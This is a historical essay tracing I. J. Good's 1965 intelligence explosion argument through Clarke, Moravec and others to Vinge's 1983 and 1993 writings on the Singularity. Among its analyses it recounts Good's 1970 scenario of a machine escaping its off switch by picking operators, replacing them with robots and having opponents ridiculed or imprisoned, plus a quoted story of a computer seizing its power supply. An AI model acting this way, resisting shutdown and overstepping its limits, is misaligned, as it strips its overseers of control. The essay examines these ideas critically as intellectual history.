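# How Vernor Vinge took up I. J. Good's intelligence explosion argument, 1983 to 1993

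## What did Good argue in 1965, and who was Vinge?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which machines that are better than people at designing machines build even better ones, which do the same in turn, until human intelligence is far behind. The British statistician I. J. Good published the idea under that name in 1965. In 1993 the American mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge quoted Good's argument in a paper on what Vinge called the Singularity, the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, after which he thought earlier models of the future would fail. Good thought human survival depended on building a smarter-than-human machine soon, with the proviso that it be docile, whereas Vinge expected what he called a Post-Human era, in which people would no longer direct events.

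Only part of how Good's argument reached Vinge is documented. Vinge said he had reached the main idea before he found it in Good's work, so it matters exactly what Good had published and when.

### The two men

Irving John Good (1916–2009) came from a Polish Jewish family in London and took a doctorate in mathematics at Cambridge. He got his war work through chess when Hugh Alexander, the reigning British champion, recruited him to Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, according to James Barrat's *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from his book on the dangers of AI. Good became chief statistician to Alan Turing there, and the two talked about intelligent machines and automatic chess players. They worked together again at the University of Manchester after the war. The codebreaking produced the Good–Turing estimator, which gives the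 probability that the next observation will be of a kind not seen before. Good was also a lifelong Bayesian, meaning that he gave a claim a starting probability and revised it as evidence came in. By 1965 he held research posts at Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory, according to History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*. Two years later he moved to Virginia Tech, where he spent the rest of his career.

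Vernor Vinge (1944–2024) was a generation younger than Good, and was an undergraduate or a recent graduate when Good's chapter came out. Born in Waukesha, Wisconsin, he studied at Michigan State University, took his doctorate at the University of California, San Diego, and taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University. He began his science fiction career in 1966. He became well known for the novella *True Names* (1981), one of the first stories with a fully worked-out cyberspace, and went on to win three Hugo Awards for best novel. He presented the Singularity to both academic and science fiction audiences.

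### The argument in five steps

Good's case fits in a single paragraph. flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, a blog post, reproduces it whole, and it comes apart into five steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. The design of machines is one of these intellectual activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines, an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, and human intelligence would be left far behind.
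4. The first ultraintelligent machine is thus the last invention that people need ever make.
5. Step 4 holds only if the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Step 1 defines a machine that can beat every person at every kind of mental work. This is a very high bar, and the definition doesn't claim that such a machine can exist. Step 2 is the easily granted premise that engineering is a kind of mental work. Steps 3 and 4 are inferences. Step 5, called the "docility clause" here, is a condition on step 4 alone, so the explosion in step 3 would come whether or not the machine was docile.

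Most of the difficulty is in step 3, which contains two inferences. The first is sound enough. If people built the first ultraintelligent machine and it designs better than any person, it can probably improve on its own design. The second is that such improvements would lead to an explosion, which requires that the gains continue without shrinking too quickly. Steps 1 and 2 don't guarantee that. If each generation of machines adds half as much ability as the one before it, the gains run 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on, a sum that never passes 2. The machines then level off somewhere above human ability, however many generations there are. Although Good put probabilities on nearly everything else, including the existence of God, he wrote "unquestionably" here, where the conclusion depends on an assumption about returns to intelligence.

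Step 4 also requires that the machine invent things for people's benefit. Good called the machine the last invention that man *need* make, meaning that people could stop inventing because they would no longer have to. Whether they would still have any say in what happened next depends on the docility clause.

In this clause, Good required that the machine tell its builders how to control it, not that they already know how. Barrat takes this as an admission that people will not know how to do it on their own, which seems the natural reading. The argument is also circular, because the machine must already be docile before anyone can rely on its advice about how to keep it so. Good's paragraph does not explain where the initial docility comes from.

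Readers often see the passage without its final clause, about docility. *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, by Connolly, Althaus and Skipper, quotes the clause in full, but organism.earth's web collection *All quotes from Irving John Good's* stops at the last invention. When Good restated the argument as a forecast later in the chapter, he repeated the explosion and the last invention but left out the docility.

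After that clause in the original paragraph, Good wrote that it was curious how seldom people made this point outside science fiction, and added, "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously." The best-known restatement of his argument later came from Vinge, a science fiction writer.

### Where the paragraph sits

Good made the intelligence explosion argument in *Speculations concerning the first ultraintelligent machine* (1965), a chapter on pages 31 to 88 of the sixth volume of *Advances in Computers*, a technical series from Academic Press. The argument appears in the section on ultraintelligent machines and their value, which starts on page 33. By page 37 Good has moved on to communication, and he then covers recall, information retrieval and the physical basis of meaning. Most of the chapter sets out a "subassembly" theory of the brain, which modifies the psychologist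 Donald Hebb's theory of cell assemblies. In Good's version, memories and meanings reside in overlapping groups of neurons that tend to fire together.

Good included a theory of the brain because he held that nobody could design an ultraintelligent machine without understanding more about the brain, human thought, or both. According to the abstract in the Virginia Tech reprint of his chapter, the first such machine would most likely incorporate "vast artificial neural circuitry". Ultraintelligent machines would design all later ones, and Good asked, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

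The chapter opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." According to Barrat, Good believed this because he thought that war, pollution and the nuclear arms race had become too difficult for human thinking to solve, and that better thinking would have to come from machines. This is Barrat's inference, based partly on what Good's friends said about the war years, but it is consistent with a passage he quotes from the chapter. In it, Good says that the machines will create social problems but might also solve them, along with those "created by microbes and men". Good expected people to fear and respect such machines, and perhaps even to love them.

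Good thought people needed an ultraintelligent machine badly and soon, and that they had to secure its docility on the way, so the docility clause was not a case for holding back. He thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century, and that the explosion that followed would "transform society in an unimaginable way". The century ended without one. The word "unimaginable", together with his question about principles nobody could guess, shows that Good had noticed in passing that people could not foresee what would follow, which Vinge would later make the defining feature of the Singularity.

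Sources date Good's chapter differently. The Virginia Tech reprint carries a 1965 copyright line, but some bibliographies list the same pages as Good (1966), most likely because the publisher copyrighted the volume in 1965 and it reached shops and library catalogues the following year. The flyingpenguin post uses 1964, the date of Good's last revision. The ideas are at least two years older than the book. According to Good's own note on the text, which the post also reproduces, he gave talks on the subject in Los Angeles in October 1962 and to an engineers' meeting in January 1963, finished a first draft that April, and amended it slightly in May 1964.

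### Good's earlier versions

They are older than the talks. In 1951, Good's *Review of D. R. Hartree, Calculating Instruments and Machines* suggested that a machine would probably cross the threshold from man's intellectual inferior to his superior if it "could do its own programming". That sentence describes a machine working on itself, but not an intelligence explosion.

Good introduced the idea of an explosion in a lecture at IBM's research centre in Yorktown Heights, New York, on 17 December 1958, which IBM printed the following June. (Barrat writes that IBM approached Good in 1960, but the date on the lecture rules that out.) *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959) is mostly about the perceptron, Frank Rosenblatt's early artificial neural network. On the last page, Good argued that once somebody had a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, they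 could use it to design a better one, and then "an 'explosion' will clearly occur". He predicted that machines would take over all the problems of science and technology and nobody would need to work. Whether this led to "a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race" would depend on how the machines handled the problem, and he thought the important thing was to give them "the aim of serving human beings".

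This is blunter than anything in the 1965 paragraph. It explicitly mentions extinction, and it makes safety depend on what the builders put into the machine, whereas in the later version they wait for the machine's advice. In 1958 Good also suspected that no mechanical brain would be much use until it came near a "critical size". If so, the world would pass very quickly from having no good machines to having a great many exceedingly good ones. He therefore favoured simulating intelligence on ordinary computers, because that would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

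Others had come close to the idea before Good. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas on the subject, Muehlhauser (2012) quotes a 1949 lecture in which the mathematician John von Neumann said that above a critical size, automata could produce ever more complex automata and the process could "become explosive". Muehlhauser also notes that in 1951 Turing expected machines to outstrip human powers and at some stage to take control. Turing and Good may have shared some of these ideas, given their conversations at Bletchley Park. Muehlhauser still credits the intelligence explosion to Good's 1959 text, and reasonably so, because in that text the machine's skill as a designer drives the process.

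Good's third version of the argument, the 1962 essay *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* in the anthology *The Scientist Speculates*, is the most playful and in some ways the most careful. It describes how one might reach the starting point that the 1965 definition takes for granted. One would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the cost, one could probably match a human baby, and for a small percentage more, the baby Newton. One would then educate the machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. An "explosive development in science" would follow, by which Good meant much faster progress than in any science before. His endnote to the phrase cites the 1951 review and the IBM lecture, so he clearly regarded the three as one line of thought.

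The essay also contains objections that the 1965 paragraph leaves out. A selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, so Good suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. Too many neurons, real or artificial, might cause insuperable problems of organisation and leave a brain "mentally unbalanced", much as firms and countries can grow too big. There might even be a ceiling on machine intelligence, though Good thought it "odds on" that there was none. If there was one, he put his hope in specially bred men and women, an early form of what Vinge would call intelligence amplification. An editorial note at the end adds that some scientific problems might resist even a high-quality artificial intelligence for a very long time. These doubts bear directly on the weak half of step 3, but Good still wrote in the same essay that the explosive development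 would "unquestionably" come.

On control, Good wrote that the machines should be properly "motivated" and that there should sooner or later be only one, an oracle under the United Nations, because rival machines might come into conflict. If America and Russia each built one before then, he supposed that the two would simply decide to join up.

At IBM, Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which points to 1978 with a range from about 1972 to 1988. In 1962 he named 1978 again. In the 1965 chapter he said only that the odds were better than even before the end of the century. He returned to the subject in papers of 1970 and 1982, but Vinge quoted the 1965 paragraph.

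Four dates mark the way from there:

- 1965: Good's chapter appears in *Advances in Computers*.
- 1983: Vinge writes about the singularity in a short magazine essay.
- 1992: Vinge publishes *A Fire Upon the Deep*, a novel set in a galaxy divided into Zones of Thought, regions that each have their own physical limit on how intelligent anything can be.
- 1993: Vinge presents "The Coming Technological Singularity" at a NASA symposium and quotes Good's argument in it.

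## Who repeated Good's argument between 1965 and 1993?

Short histories of the subject tend to say that Good's 1965 chapter was neglected and discovered late. You On AI's *I. J. Good*, a web biography, says for example that the chapter "attracted little attention for years" and then gradually became a founding text. The biography gives no figures, and nobody seems to have published yearly citation counts for the period before 1993, so the claim rests on impression.

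A citation count would be hard to interpret anyway. Some bibliographies date Good's chapter to 1965 and others to 1966, and most of its pages deal with his subassembly theory of the brain, so a psychologist could cite it without mentioning ultraintelligent machines. A citation index would also miss popular accounts such as Arthur C. Clarke's 1968 magazine article, which described the intelligence explosion to a mass readership. A great many people may well have met the argument even if scholars rarely cited the chapter.

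Barrat says that people who quote Good's paragraph almost always leave out the docility clause and the chapter's opening sentence, where Good says that human survival depends on building the machine early. This may be true of recent quotations, but Clarke and the engineer Julius Lukasiewicz, who both drew on Good within ten years of the chapter's publication, each kept a version of the opening sentence.

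### Good's own later papers

Good himself returned to the argument in *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), published in the first issue of the *International Journal of Environmental Studies*. Most of the paper is a general forecast, in which Good sorted computers into thirteen generations, five of them still to come, and proposed a "press-button peace" based on computerised cooperation between countries. He also referred to his published argument, expected an ultraintelligent machine within a few decades, and stressed its dangers as well as its promise.

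Good proposed that somebody start an association to deal with the dangers, and he hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the implications and safeguards by 1980. In the extracts that Muehlhauser quotes, he argued that even if the chance of such a machine arriving soon was small, the repercussions "would be so enormous, good or bad" that it was not too early to think about them. This is a better argument for taking the matter seriously than his 1965 claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, because it does not require the reader to believe that the explosion will happen.

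The paper also has an answer to people who thought they could always switch off the power. Good imagined the machine getting round the switch in stages:

1. It recommends who should operate it, and recommends paying them well.
2. It picks older men, who would not worry about losing their jobs.
3. It replaces these operators with robots, so that no person is left at the switch.
4. It has its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed.

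In the early stages, the machine needs no force because it only gives advice, which people take because it looks sensible. They could refuse, but an owner who refuses all of a machine's advice gets no benefit from having built it. Good concluded that people had to watch the machine's "motivation", as they should with politicians.

This is hard to reconcile with the docility clause. Good's safeguard in 1965 was that the machine would tell people how to control it, but in the 1970 paper the machine escapes control through the advice it gives. Good could correctly reply that a docile machine would not give such advice, but people would still need a way to tell a docile machine from one that behaves well only until the robots arrive. The 1970 paper is much closer than the 1965 paragraph to Vinge's later objection to confinement.

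Good also wrote about extinction, as he had at IBM. He thought that if machines took over and people died out, the society of machines might carry on in a complex and interesting way, though nobody would be there to take an interest in it. Assuming that machines cannot be conscious, he gave this "zombie world" a utility of zero. He gave a negative utility to human societies in which most people had lived in misery while a few lived in luxury, and concluded that the zombie world was preferable to them. This follows from the utilities he chose, but he compared the zombie world only with the worst societies, and it would be worse than any society with positive utility.

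Few readers seem to have taken up these ideas. The paper appeared in a new journal of environmental studies, an odd place to look for them, and for a while it was better known for what it let slip about a still-secret Bletchley Park codebreaking machine.

Good's paper "Ethical Machines" (1982) was his last retelling of the argument before Vinge's magazine essay. Good wrote that the problems of philosophy were "nowhere near solution" after 2,500 years, and he asked whether people had to solve them before they could design an adequate ethical machine. He could not rule out building an ultraintelligent machine first and then asking it for the answers. This is appealing because the machine would by definition be a better philosopher than anyone alive. But if its builders have not settled what is right, they cannot easily check its answers, and they have to live with the machine while they wait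 for them. Good's earlier docility clause is circular in the same way, because it relies on the machine's advice about how to control it.

Good continued to consider the problem of control, and in 1970 he treated it more seriously than before. But the only work by Good in Vinge's 1993 source list is the 1965 chapter, and there is no sign that Vinge knew the later papers.

### Clarke's version for Playboy

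Clarke gave the argument its largest known readership of the period. His article *The Mind of the Machine* appeared in the December 1968 issue of Playboy, which then sold several million copies a month. He was already famous as a science fiction writer, and *2001: A Space Odyssey* had reached cinemas that spring.

He described the intelligence explosion in his own words before introducing Good. Once electronic intelligence passed a certain border, he wrote, there would be "a kind of chain reaction, because the machines will rapidly improve themselves". Intelligent machines would give way to ultraintelligent ones within a very few computer generations, each lasting perhaps only a few months. This implies that the change would take something like a year or two, a timetable that Good's paragraph doesn't give.

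When Clarke compared the process to a chain reaction, he assumed, as Good had, that the gains would not shrink too quickly, but he gave no reason to expect this. He quoted Marvin Minsky, the MIT artificial intelligence researcher, who thought it unreasonable that machines "could become nearly as intelligent as we are and then stop". This is a good argument against a halt at exactly the human level, which would be a strange coincidence, but it does not rule out a halt some way above that level.

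Clarke then introduced Good as a scientist who had given much thought to the matter, placing him at Trinity College, Oxford, although Good had left for Virginia the year before. He reported Good's belief that the survival of civilisation might depend on building such machines. He quoted the line about the last invention that man need make, but not the docility clause. Clarke may not have cut the clause himself, because Good left it out when he restated the line later in his own chapter. Both the restatement and Clarke's version also lack the "ever" of Good's famous paragraph, so Clarke may have been quoting the restatement.

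Clarke's essay leaves out Good's docility clause, and its argument is incomplete without it. Clarke explained Good's hope by saying that if the machines really were more intelligent than people, "they can answer all our questions and solve all our problems". The docility clause addressed whether machines able to do this would actually do it.

Clarke had noticed the danger independently. He quoted Good as saying that building an ultraintelligent machine was playing with fire, and that fire had once helped people keep "the other animals at bay". Clarke answered that this time "we may be the 'other animals'; and look what's happened to them."

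Much of the rest of the essay describes life after people have stopped being "the dominant species on this planet". Clarke thought the best human population for an automated world would probably be very low, perhaps a million, and joked that the machines might order euthanasia for everyone with an IQ under 150. The land would go back to wilderness. A culture of ultraintelligent machines would be "going its own unfathomable way" somewhere in the deep sea or in orbit, and its knowledge would be open to people even where they could not understand it. Clarke wrote that, in one sense, history would have come to an end.

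Clarke expected the two societies to get along for many centuries at least. As a remote analogy, he offered the Amish of Pennsylvania, who prosper inside a larger society whose technology they reject. The analogy is weak. The Amish are protected by laws that their neighbours made and also live under, and Clarke did not explain why machines with "wholly incomprehensible" goals would extend similar protection to people. He may have seen this weakness himself, because he closed with Fredric Brown's short story about a supercomputer that is asked whether there is a God. The machine first makes sure that no human controls its power supply, and then replies, "Now there is."

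Clarke's essay therefore gave readers in 1968 the intelligence explosion, the last invention, the end of human dominance and the idea that people could not follow what came afterwards. These ideas make up a large part of what Vinge published in 1993, and Clarke was fairly cheerful about them. Vinge's 1993 source list does not include the essay. It cannot have been his only source for Good's argument, because *The Coming Technological Singularity* quotes Good's definition of the ultraintelligent machine word for word, and Clarke's essay does not contain that definition.

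### Kubrick, HAL and the novel

The same year, the film *2001* brought Good's name to another large audience, but with much less of his argument. Its director, Stanley Kubrick, had hired Good as a consultant on computers. The film's computer, HAL 9000, talks and plays chess, and it kills most of its spaceship's crew. The Guardian's obituary of Good, which MacTutor's *Irving John "Jack" Good* reprints, suggests that his 1965 writings must have made him the obvious person to ask.

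Sources disagree about when he did the work. *Professor Jack Good*, the Telegraph's obituary, describes it as one of his first assignments in America, which would mean 1967 or later. The archivists at Virginia Tech put it before his move. The earlier date looks right, at least for the start of his involvement, because Kubrick's team filmed interviews with Good and other scientists for a prologue to the film in 1966, according to Gizmodo.

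Kubrick planned to open 2001: A Space Odyssey with about ten minutes of black-and-white interviews with 21 scientists, including Good and the astronomer Bernard Lovell, mainly about the possibility of extraterrestrial life. According to his own account on Scraps from the Loft, a film site that reprints some of the transcripts, he dropped the idea right after the first screening for MGM executives. The footage is lost, but Kubrick's assistant Anthony Frewin later found the transcripts and edited them for a book. Good stood by his suggestion that computers might have personality traits. He said that his Windows 98 machine told lies and often forced him to shut it down improperly, and that people would call such behaviour neurotic in a human being.

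The Telegraph's obituary goes further and says that Clarke quoted Good's paper in the novel *2001* to explain how HAL had acquired a mind of its own, but the novel credits Good with work on neural networks. It says that in the 1980s Minsky and Good had shown how these networks could be generated automatically, so that engineers could grow an artificial brain much as a human brain develops, without ever knowing its details. The Chessprogramming wiki likewise connects the two men's appearance in the story with self-replicating machines. The novel's account is somewhat related to Good's chapter, which says the first ultraintelligent machine would probably contain a vast artificial neural network. But the novel doesn't describe an intelligence explosion, since HAL never designs a better computer and no character expects it to.

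Audiences took from *2001* the idea of a capable machine that stops obeying, the failure that Good's docility proviso was supposed to exclude. Clarke's magazine essay included the intelligence explosion but left out the proviso. Anyone who knew both the film and the essay could have reconstructed Good's argument. A science fiction writer of Vinge's generation very likely knew the film, but that would not have given him Good's paragraph itself.

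### Lukasiewicz and the survival sentence

Lukasiewicz's "The Ignorance Explosion" (1974) follows Good's wording more closely than any other early text in Muehlhauser's timeline. Lukasiewicz wrote, "The survival of man may depend on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". This is the opening sentence of Good's chapter with "depends" changed to "may depend". The match is too close to be a coincidence, so Lukasiewicz had read either Good or someone who quoted him.

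After taking up Good's sentence about survival, Lukasiewicz immediately added that the machine might instead seize control and leave people with no role, or bring some new kind of life into being. Good had opened his chapter with that sentence and stated his condition, that the machine be docile, further down. Lukasiewicz stated no condition and presented the hope and the threat together as two possibilities.

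Lukasiewicz added that a merely intelligent man was unlikely to be able to predict the impact of an ultraintelligent device, though the temptation to speculate seemed irresistible. Muehlhauser lists the passage under this idea and refers the reader to Vinge's 1993 paper, which the passage does resemble. Good had asked who he was to guess what principles the machines would devise, which is a doubt about their engineering. Lukasiewicz applied the same doubt to everything the machine would do to the world, but he did so in a sentence or two and did not ask what such a limit would mean for forecasting in general. Nothing connects Vinge with the article, and the resemblance is weak evidence that he had seen it, since anyone who takes Good's definition seriously can reach the same doubt in one step.

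Other writers predicted the takeover without relying on Good's intelligence explosion. Muehlhauser also quotes a 1966 argument by Cade, which is based on rivalry between nations. A country that had paid for a superhuman machine would want to use it fully, so it would let the machine make major policy decisions. Limiting the machine's data would make its decisions worse, while giving it everything would amount to handing over the government. A nation that gave it everything would quickly come to dominate the rest, so its rivals would have to do the same or submit, until a single authority ruled the whole Earth. Cade's argument requires only that the machine govern better than people do and that nations compete.

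Cade's case is a reason for caution about claims of influence. By the mid-1960s, a person could conclude through several different lines of reasoning that human control would end, so a later writer who shares Good's conclusion has not necessarily read him. Shared wording, as with Lukasiewicz, is much better evidence of influence.

### Michie, an old friend

Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence, is the person most likely to have absorbed Good's ideas without needing to read the chapter. The two men worked together at Bletchley Park, where, according to the Telegraph's obituary, they fantasised about machines that could learn.

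Michie and Johnston (1984) wrote *The Creative Computer* for the intelligent layman, and their introduction follows the same pattern as the opening of Good's chapter. They began with a world close to disaster from war, over-population, unemployment and the threat of nuclear extinction. They asked whether machines could conceive solutions that had escaped human minds, and answered that in principle they could and one day would. With the new technology, they said, the future looked brighter than anyone could imagine, and without it "we may have no future at all."

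Michie and Johnston also came close to the first step of Good's argument when they discussed the shortage of programmers. According to a table in their opening chapter, the hardware performance that a given sum could buy grew a millionfold between 1955 and 1985, while a programmer's productivity grew 3.6 times. Hiring more programmers could not close that gap, so they wanted systems with built-in intelligence that could write software from a general statement of what the user required. Machines that write programs do some of the work of making better machines. But Michie and Johnston presented this as relief for an overstretched industry and did not suggest that it would lead to runaway improvement.

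Michie and Johnston worried about control for a different reason from Good's. They argued that computer systems would become too complex and opaque to control unless they fitted the "human window", meaning that people could follow how they worked. If the operators of power stations or military warning systems no longer understood them, the result could be a crisis even if the machines had no aims of their own. Their remedy was to make computers think more like people. Good had assumed that ultraintelligent machines would design their successors on principles he could not guess. By Michie and Johnston's standard, such a machine would be out of control from the start, however docile it was.

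*The Creative Computer* came out a year after Vinge's magazine essay, so it cannot have prompted the essay. The second edition of Michie's *On Machine Intelligence*, which was aimed at specialists, came out later still, in 1986. Vinge could also have found Good's argument in Christopher Evans's *The Mighty Micro* (1979), a popular British book about the future of computers that came out before his essay. Vinge's 1993 list includes neither Michie nor Evans.

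### The two books on Vinge's list

K. Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986), on molecular machinery, and Hans Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988), on robots as humanity's successors, repeated Good's argument. Vinge knew both books, but no one can show that he knew the other sources discussed here.

Moravec had been working towards his position for years. In *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (1978), written at Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory, he noted that engineers already used computers to help design most new computers and all new integrated circuits. As computers got smarter, he wrote, these design aids would improve and make more complex special hardware possible. This is Good's second step, that a clever machine can design machines, with the beginnings of the third. Moravec did not mention Good at this point and did not need to, because he was describing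 what chip makers were already doing. He also described a gradual improvement, with human engineers still in charge.

Moravec's main contribution in the essay was an estimate of when the first human-level machine might arrive, on which Good had offered little more than guesses. Moravec assumed that the brain had 40 billion neurons, each able to change state a thousand times a second, and calculated that it was about a million times as powerful as the PDP-10, a standard research computer of the day. He checked this figure against programs that imitated the retina, which ran so slowly that machine vision seemed to be 100,000 times slower than human vision. Since the visual cortex makes up about a tenth of the brain, he again arrived at a factor of a million for the whole brain.

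Moravec then used the ratio to estimate a price. Matching a human brain would take ten thousand of the fastest scientific computers, at ten million dollars each, for a total of a hundred billion dollars, "an offer easily refused". But the cost of computing had been falling tenfold every five years. At that rate, the price would fall by a factor of 10,000 in twenty years, to ten million dollars by about the end of the century. The agreement between his two estimates is weaker evidence than it appears, because both treat nerve cells as simple switches or simple image filters. The computers would also need the right programs. Moravec accepted that the programs were a matter of controversy, but argued that they might not be so hard to write, since evolution had produced fairly high intelligence several times.

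Good had said what would follow if someone built an ultraintelligent machine. Moravec gave a reason, with numbers, to expect a machine of human ability within a couple of decades, which a reader could take as the missing first half of Good's argument.

By 1988 Moravec had also made a claim similar to Good's opening sentence, which said that the survival of man depends on intelligent machines. In the passage of *Mind Children* that Muehlhauser quotes, Moravec admits that these machines threaten human existence, but argues that we have very little choice about rushing towards them "if our culture is to remain viable". He says that a deadly virus, an asteroid or some other disaster will come sooner or later, and that a bigger and more competent culture can deal with it better. Unlike Good, he wrote about the survival of a culture, which might go on with machines as its only members.

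That is a similar argument in different words, and unlike Lukasiewicz's sentence, it is not evidence of borrowing. Drexler's book is relevant to Vinge mainly because it argues for confinement. Either book could have encouraged Vinge to look for earlier writers on superhuman machines, but being in the 1993 list does not show that it led him to Good. Both books appeared after his 1983 essay, so if Vinge knew Good's argument by then, he got it from Good's chapter or from an older source.

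## Had Vinge read Good when he wrote about the singularity in 1983?

Vinge had probably not read Good's 1965 chapter when he wrote about the singularity in 1983. He first used "singularity" for the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence in 1982. He put it into print in January 1983, in a short essay whose best-known passage contains none of Good's reasoning about machines that design machines. He later spoke of Good's chapter as something he had discovered. But he also remembered hearing about another of Good's ideas in the 1960s, so he may have known Good's name for more than twenty years before he quoted the argument. Nearly all of this evidence comes from Vinge's own recollections, mostly in interviews he gave two or three decades later.

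### The 1982 panel

Vinge sat on a panel at the 1982 annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, held at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. He described it in a 2012 interview with Wired, which the blogger arclein reposted in *The Singularity With Vernor Vinge* (2012). The other panellists included Marvin Minsky and the science fiction writers Robert Sheckley and James Hogan. Vinge told the audience that human-level artificial intelligence would shake the world, and that whatever came after a superhuman intelligence would be fundamentally unintelligible. He thought the word "singularity" had probably occurred to him while he was speaking, by analogy with a black hole, from which an outsider can get only a few kinds of information.

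Vinge liked to explain the point with Mark Twain and a goldfish. If a time machine brought Twain to the twenty-first century, he would understand it within a day or two, but nobody could explain it to a goldfish. Vinge thought that after the Singularity people would be in the goldfish's position. This is a stronger claim than saying that the future is hard to predict, since Twain could not have predicted the internet but could have followed an explanation of it.

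Vinge claimed very little credit. He said that superhuman machine intelligence had been implicit in other people's work since at least the 1950s, and that the idea that people would not understand what followed was probably around too. That left only the term "singularity", which also had a precedent. In his 1958 tribute to von Neumann, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation in which von Neumann used the phrase "essential singularity". In a 2001 interview with the magazine Locus, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, Vinge said that von Neumann meant technical progress too advanced for anyone to know what came next, whereas for Vinge the fundamental cause was that technology creates something smarter than people.

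His accounts of the panel agree on the year, apart from a slip in 2003, when he gave 1982 and a few sentences later spoke of his views "since 1981". They differ a little on what he argued. In the Locus interview he recalled saying that things would be very different "very soon" after a machine merely equalled people, because the creative impetus would no longer come from people. This version is closer to Good's argument, since machines that improve machines are the obvious way for a human-level machine to transform the world so quickly. But Vinge gave this account eight years after he had quoted Good in the NASA paper, and by then he could easily have read Good's argument back into his own.

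### Moravec's objection

Vinge first met Hans Moravec at the same meeting. *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024), published after Vinge's death, includes a 2008 interview in which Vinge said that Moravec already knew all of this and agreed with everything except the word. Moravec told him that a person who took part in the change would find it smooth and perfectly clear, and said, "I intend to ride that curve."

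Moravec argues that whether something is intelligible depends on the observer. People as they are now cannot understand minds far above the human level, but a person whose own intelligence grows at the same pace never falls far behind. The physics of black holes supports his point, since a traveller who falls into a large one notices nothing special on crossing its horizon, although he is permanently lost to everyone outside.

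Vinge conceded much of this. He told Orban that his claims about unintelligibility might be moot if people became smarter along the way, and he told Wired that the later world would make sense to those who used intelligence amplification. One remaining difficulty, even for people who become smarter along the way, is speed. Vinge could imagine the whole transition taking about a hundred hours, which very few people could keep up with, though most of his friends found such a fast transition terribly unlikely.

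It is also unclear whether someone who rode the curve would still be the same person. When Wired asked Vinge about extremely long lives, he compared himself with the zygote he had grown from. He said he understood the zygote as well as it had ever understood itself, but it did not understand him very well. If Moravec rode the curve far enough, the mind that found everything clear might have about as much in common with the Moravec of 1982 as Vinge had with that zygote.

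Moravec's objection is a good answer to the claim that the change would be unintelligible to everybody, but it doesn't solve the problem of forecasting, which Vinge wrote about for Omni. Moravec expected to understand the later world once he got there, but he could not describe it in advance.

By Vinge's account, shortly before his essay appeared he discussed the subject with a man who already knew the argument, and Minsky, whom Clarke had quoted alongside Good in 1968, was on the panel. Either man could have mentioned Good, but there is no evidence that either did.

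### The essay in Omni

Vinge wrote the January 1983 "First Word," a one-page opinion column in Omni, an American magazine that mixed popular science with science fiction. He gave its length as 900 words, and in a list of his nonfiction, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he called it "My first in-print fling at the Singularity." *When Vernor Vinge Coined the Technological Singularity* (Socrates, 2012) includes a scan of the page.

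In the passage quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, Vinge predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own. Human history would then have reached "a kind of singularity", a change as impenetrable as the tangled space-time in the middle of a black hole, and people would no longer understand the world. Vinge added that this prospect already haunted a number of science fiction writers, because it made realistic extrapolation to an interstellar future impossible. Anyone who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead, he wrote, needed a nuclear war in between.

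Vinge's black hole comparison does not imply that progress will become infinitely fast, although it is easy to misread that way. He explained in his conference notes, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* (Vinge 2005), that a mathematical singularity is a place where some regularity is lost, and that nothing there has to become infinite. For example, the graph of the absolute value of *x* has a slope of −1 until *x* reaches zero and +1 afterward. The curve is continuous and stays finite near the corner, but nobody could work out the slope on the right from the slope on the left. Vinge needed a loss of regularity of this kind, in which the old trend gives no information about the new one.

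But the comparison gives no reason to expect such a failure. General relativity explains why information cannot get out of a black hole, whereas in the Omni passage Vinge only asserted that greater intelligence would block the view in a similar way.

His complaint about fiction came down to timing. An interstellar civilisation would take centuries to build, so if greater-than-human intelligence arrives within decades, any such civilisation will belong to minds that neither the author nor the reader can follow. A nuclear war helps the author because it holds technology back. Twenty years later, in an interview with Jayme Lynn Blaschke for the magazine Strange Horizons, Vinge described this as a collision between two things he liked, hard science fiction and stories on the vast timescales of Olaf Stapledon's novels. Interstellar empires now seemed to him to belong to the post-human era, and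 he found that sad.

"Impossible" is too strong, because it holds only if the machines come first. A writer who expects artificial intelligence to stall below the human level can still write a realistic story about people travelling to the stars. The complaint therefore depends on the opening prediction, for which the passage gives no argument.

### The essay beside Good's argument

The Omni passage matches very little of Good's five-step case:

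| Good's chapter (1965) | Vinge's passage (1983) |
|---|---|
| A machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity | "Intelligences greater than our own", with no definition and no mention of machines |
| Designing machines is one of these activities | No counterpart |
| Such a machine designs better ones, and an intelligence explosion follows | No counterpart: one transition, with no stages |
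| It is the last invention that people need make | No counterpart |
| Provided that it is docile | No counterpart |
| Society changes in an unimaginable way (a passing remark) | The main claim |

The passage doesn't mention Good, self-improvement or control, but it is only about a tenth of the essay, so any of these could appear elsewhere in it. Even so, Good was mainly interested in how a machine could get far ahead of people and what it could do for them, while Vinge was mainly interested in what people could say about the world afterwards.

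This difference protects Vinge from the main objection to Good, whose argument fails if the gains from each generation of machines shrink too quickly. Vinge's argument, as he put it in 1983, required only one creation sufficiently far above human intelligence, even if progress then stopped permanently.

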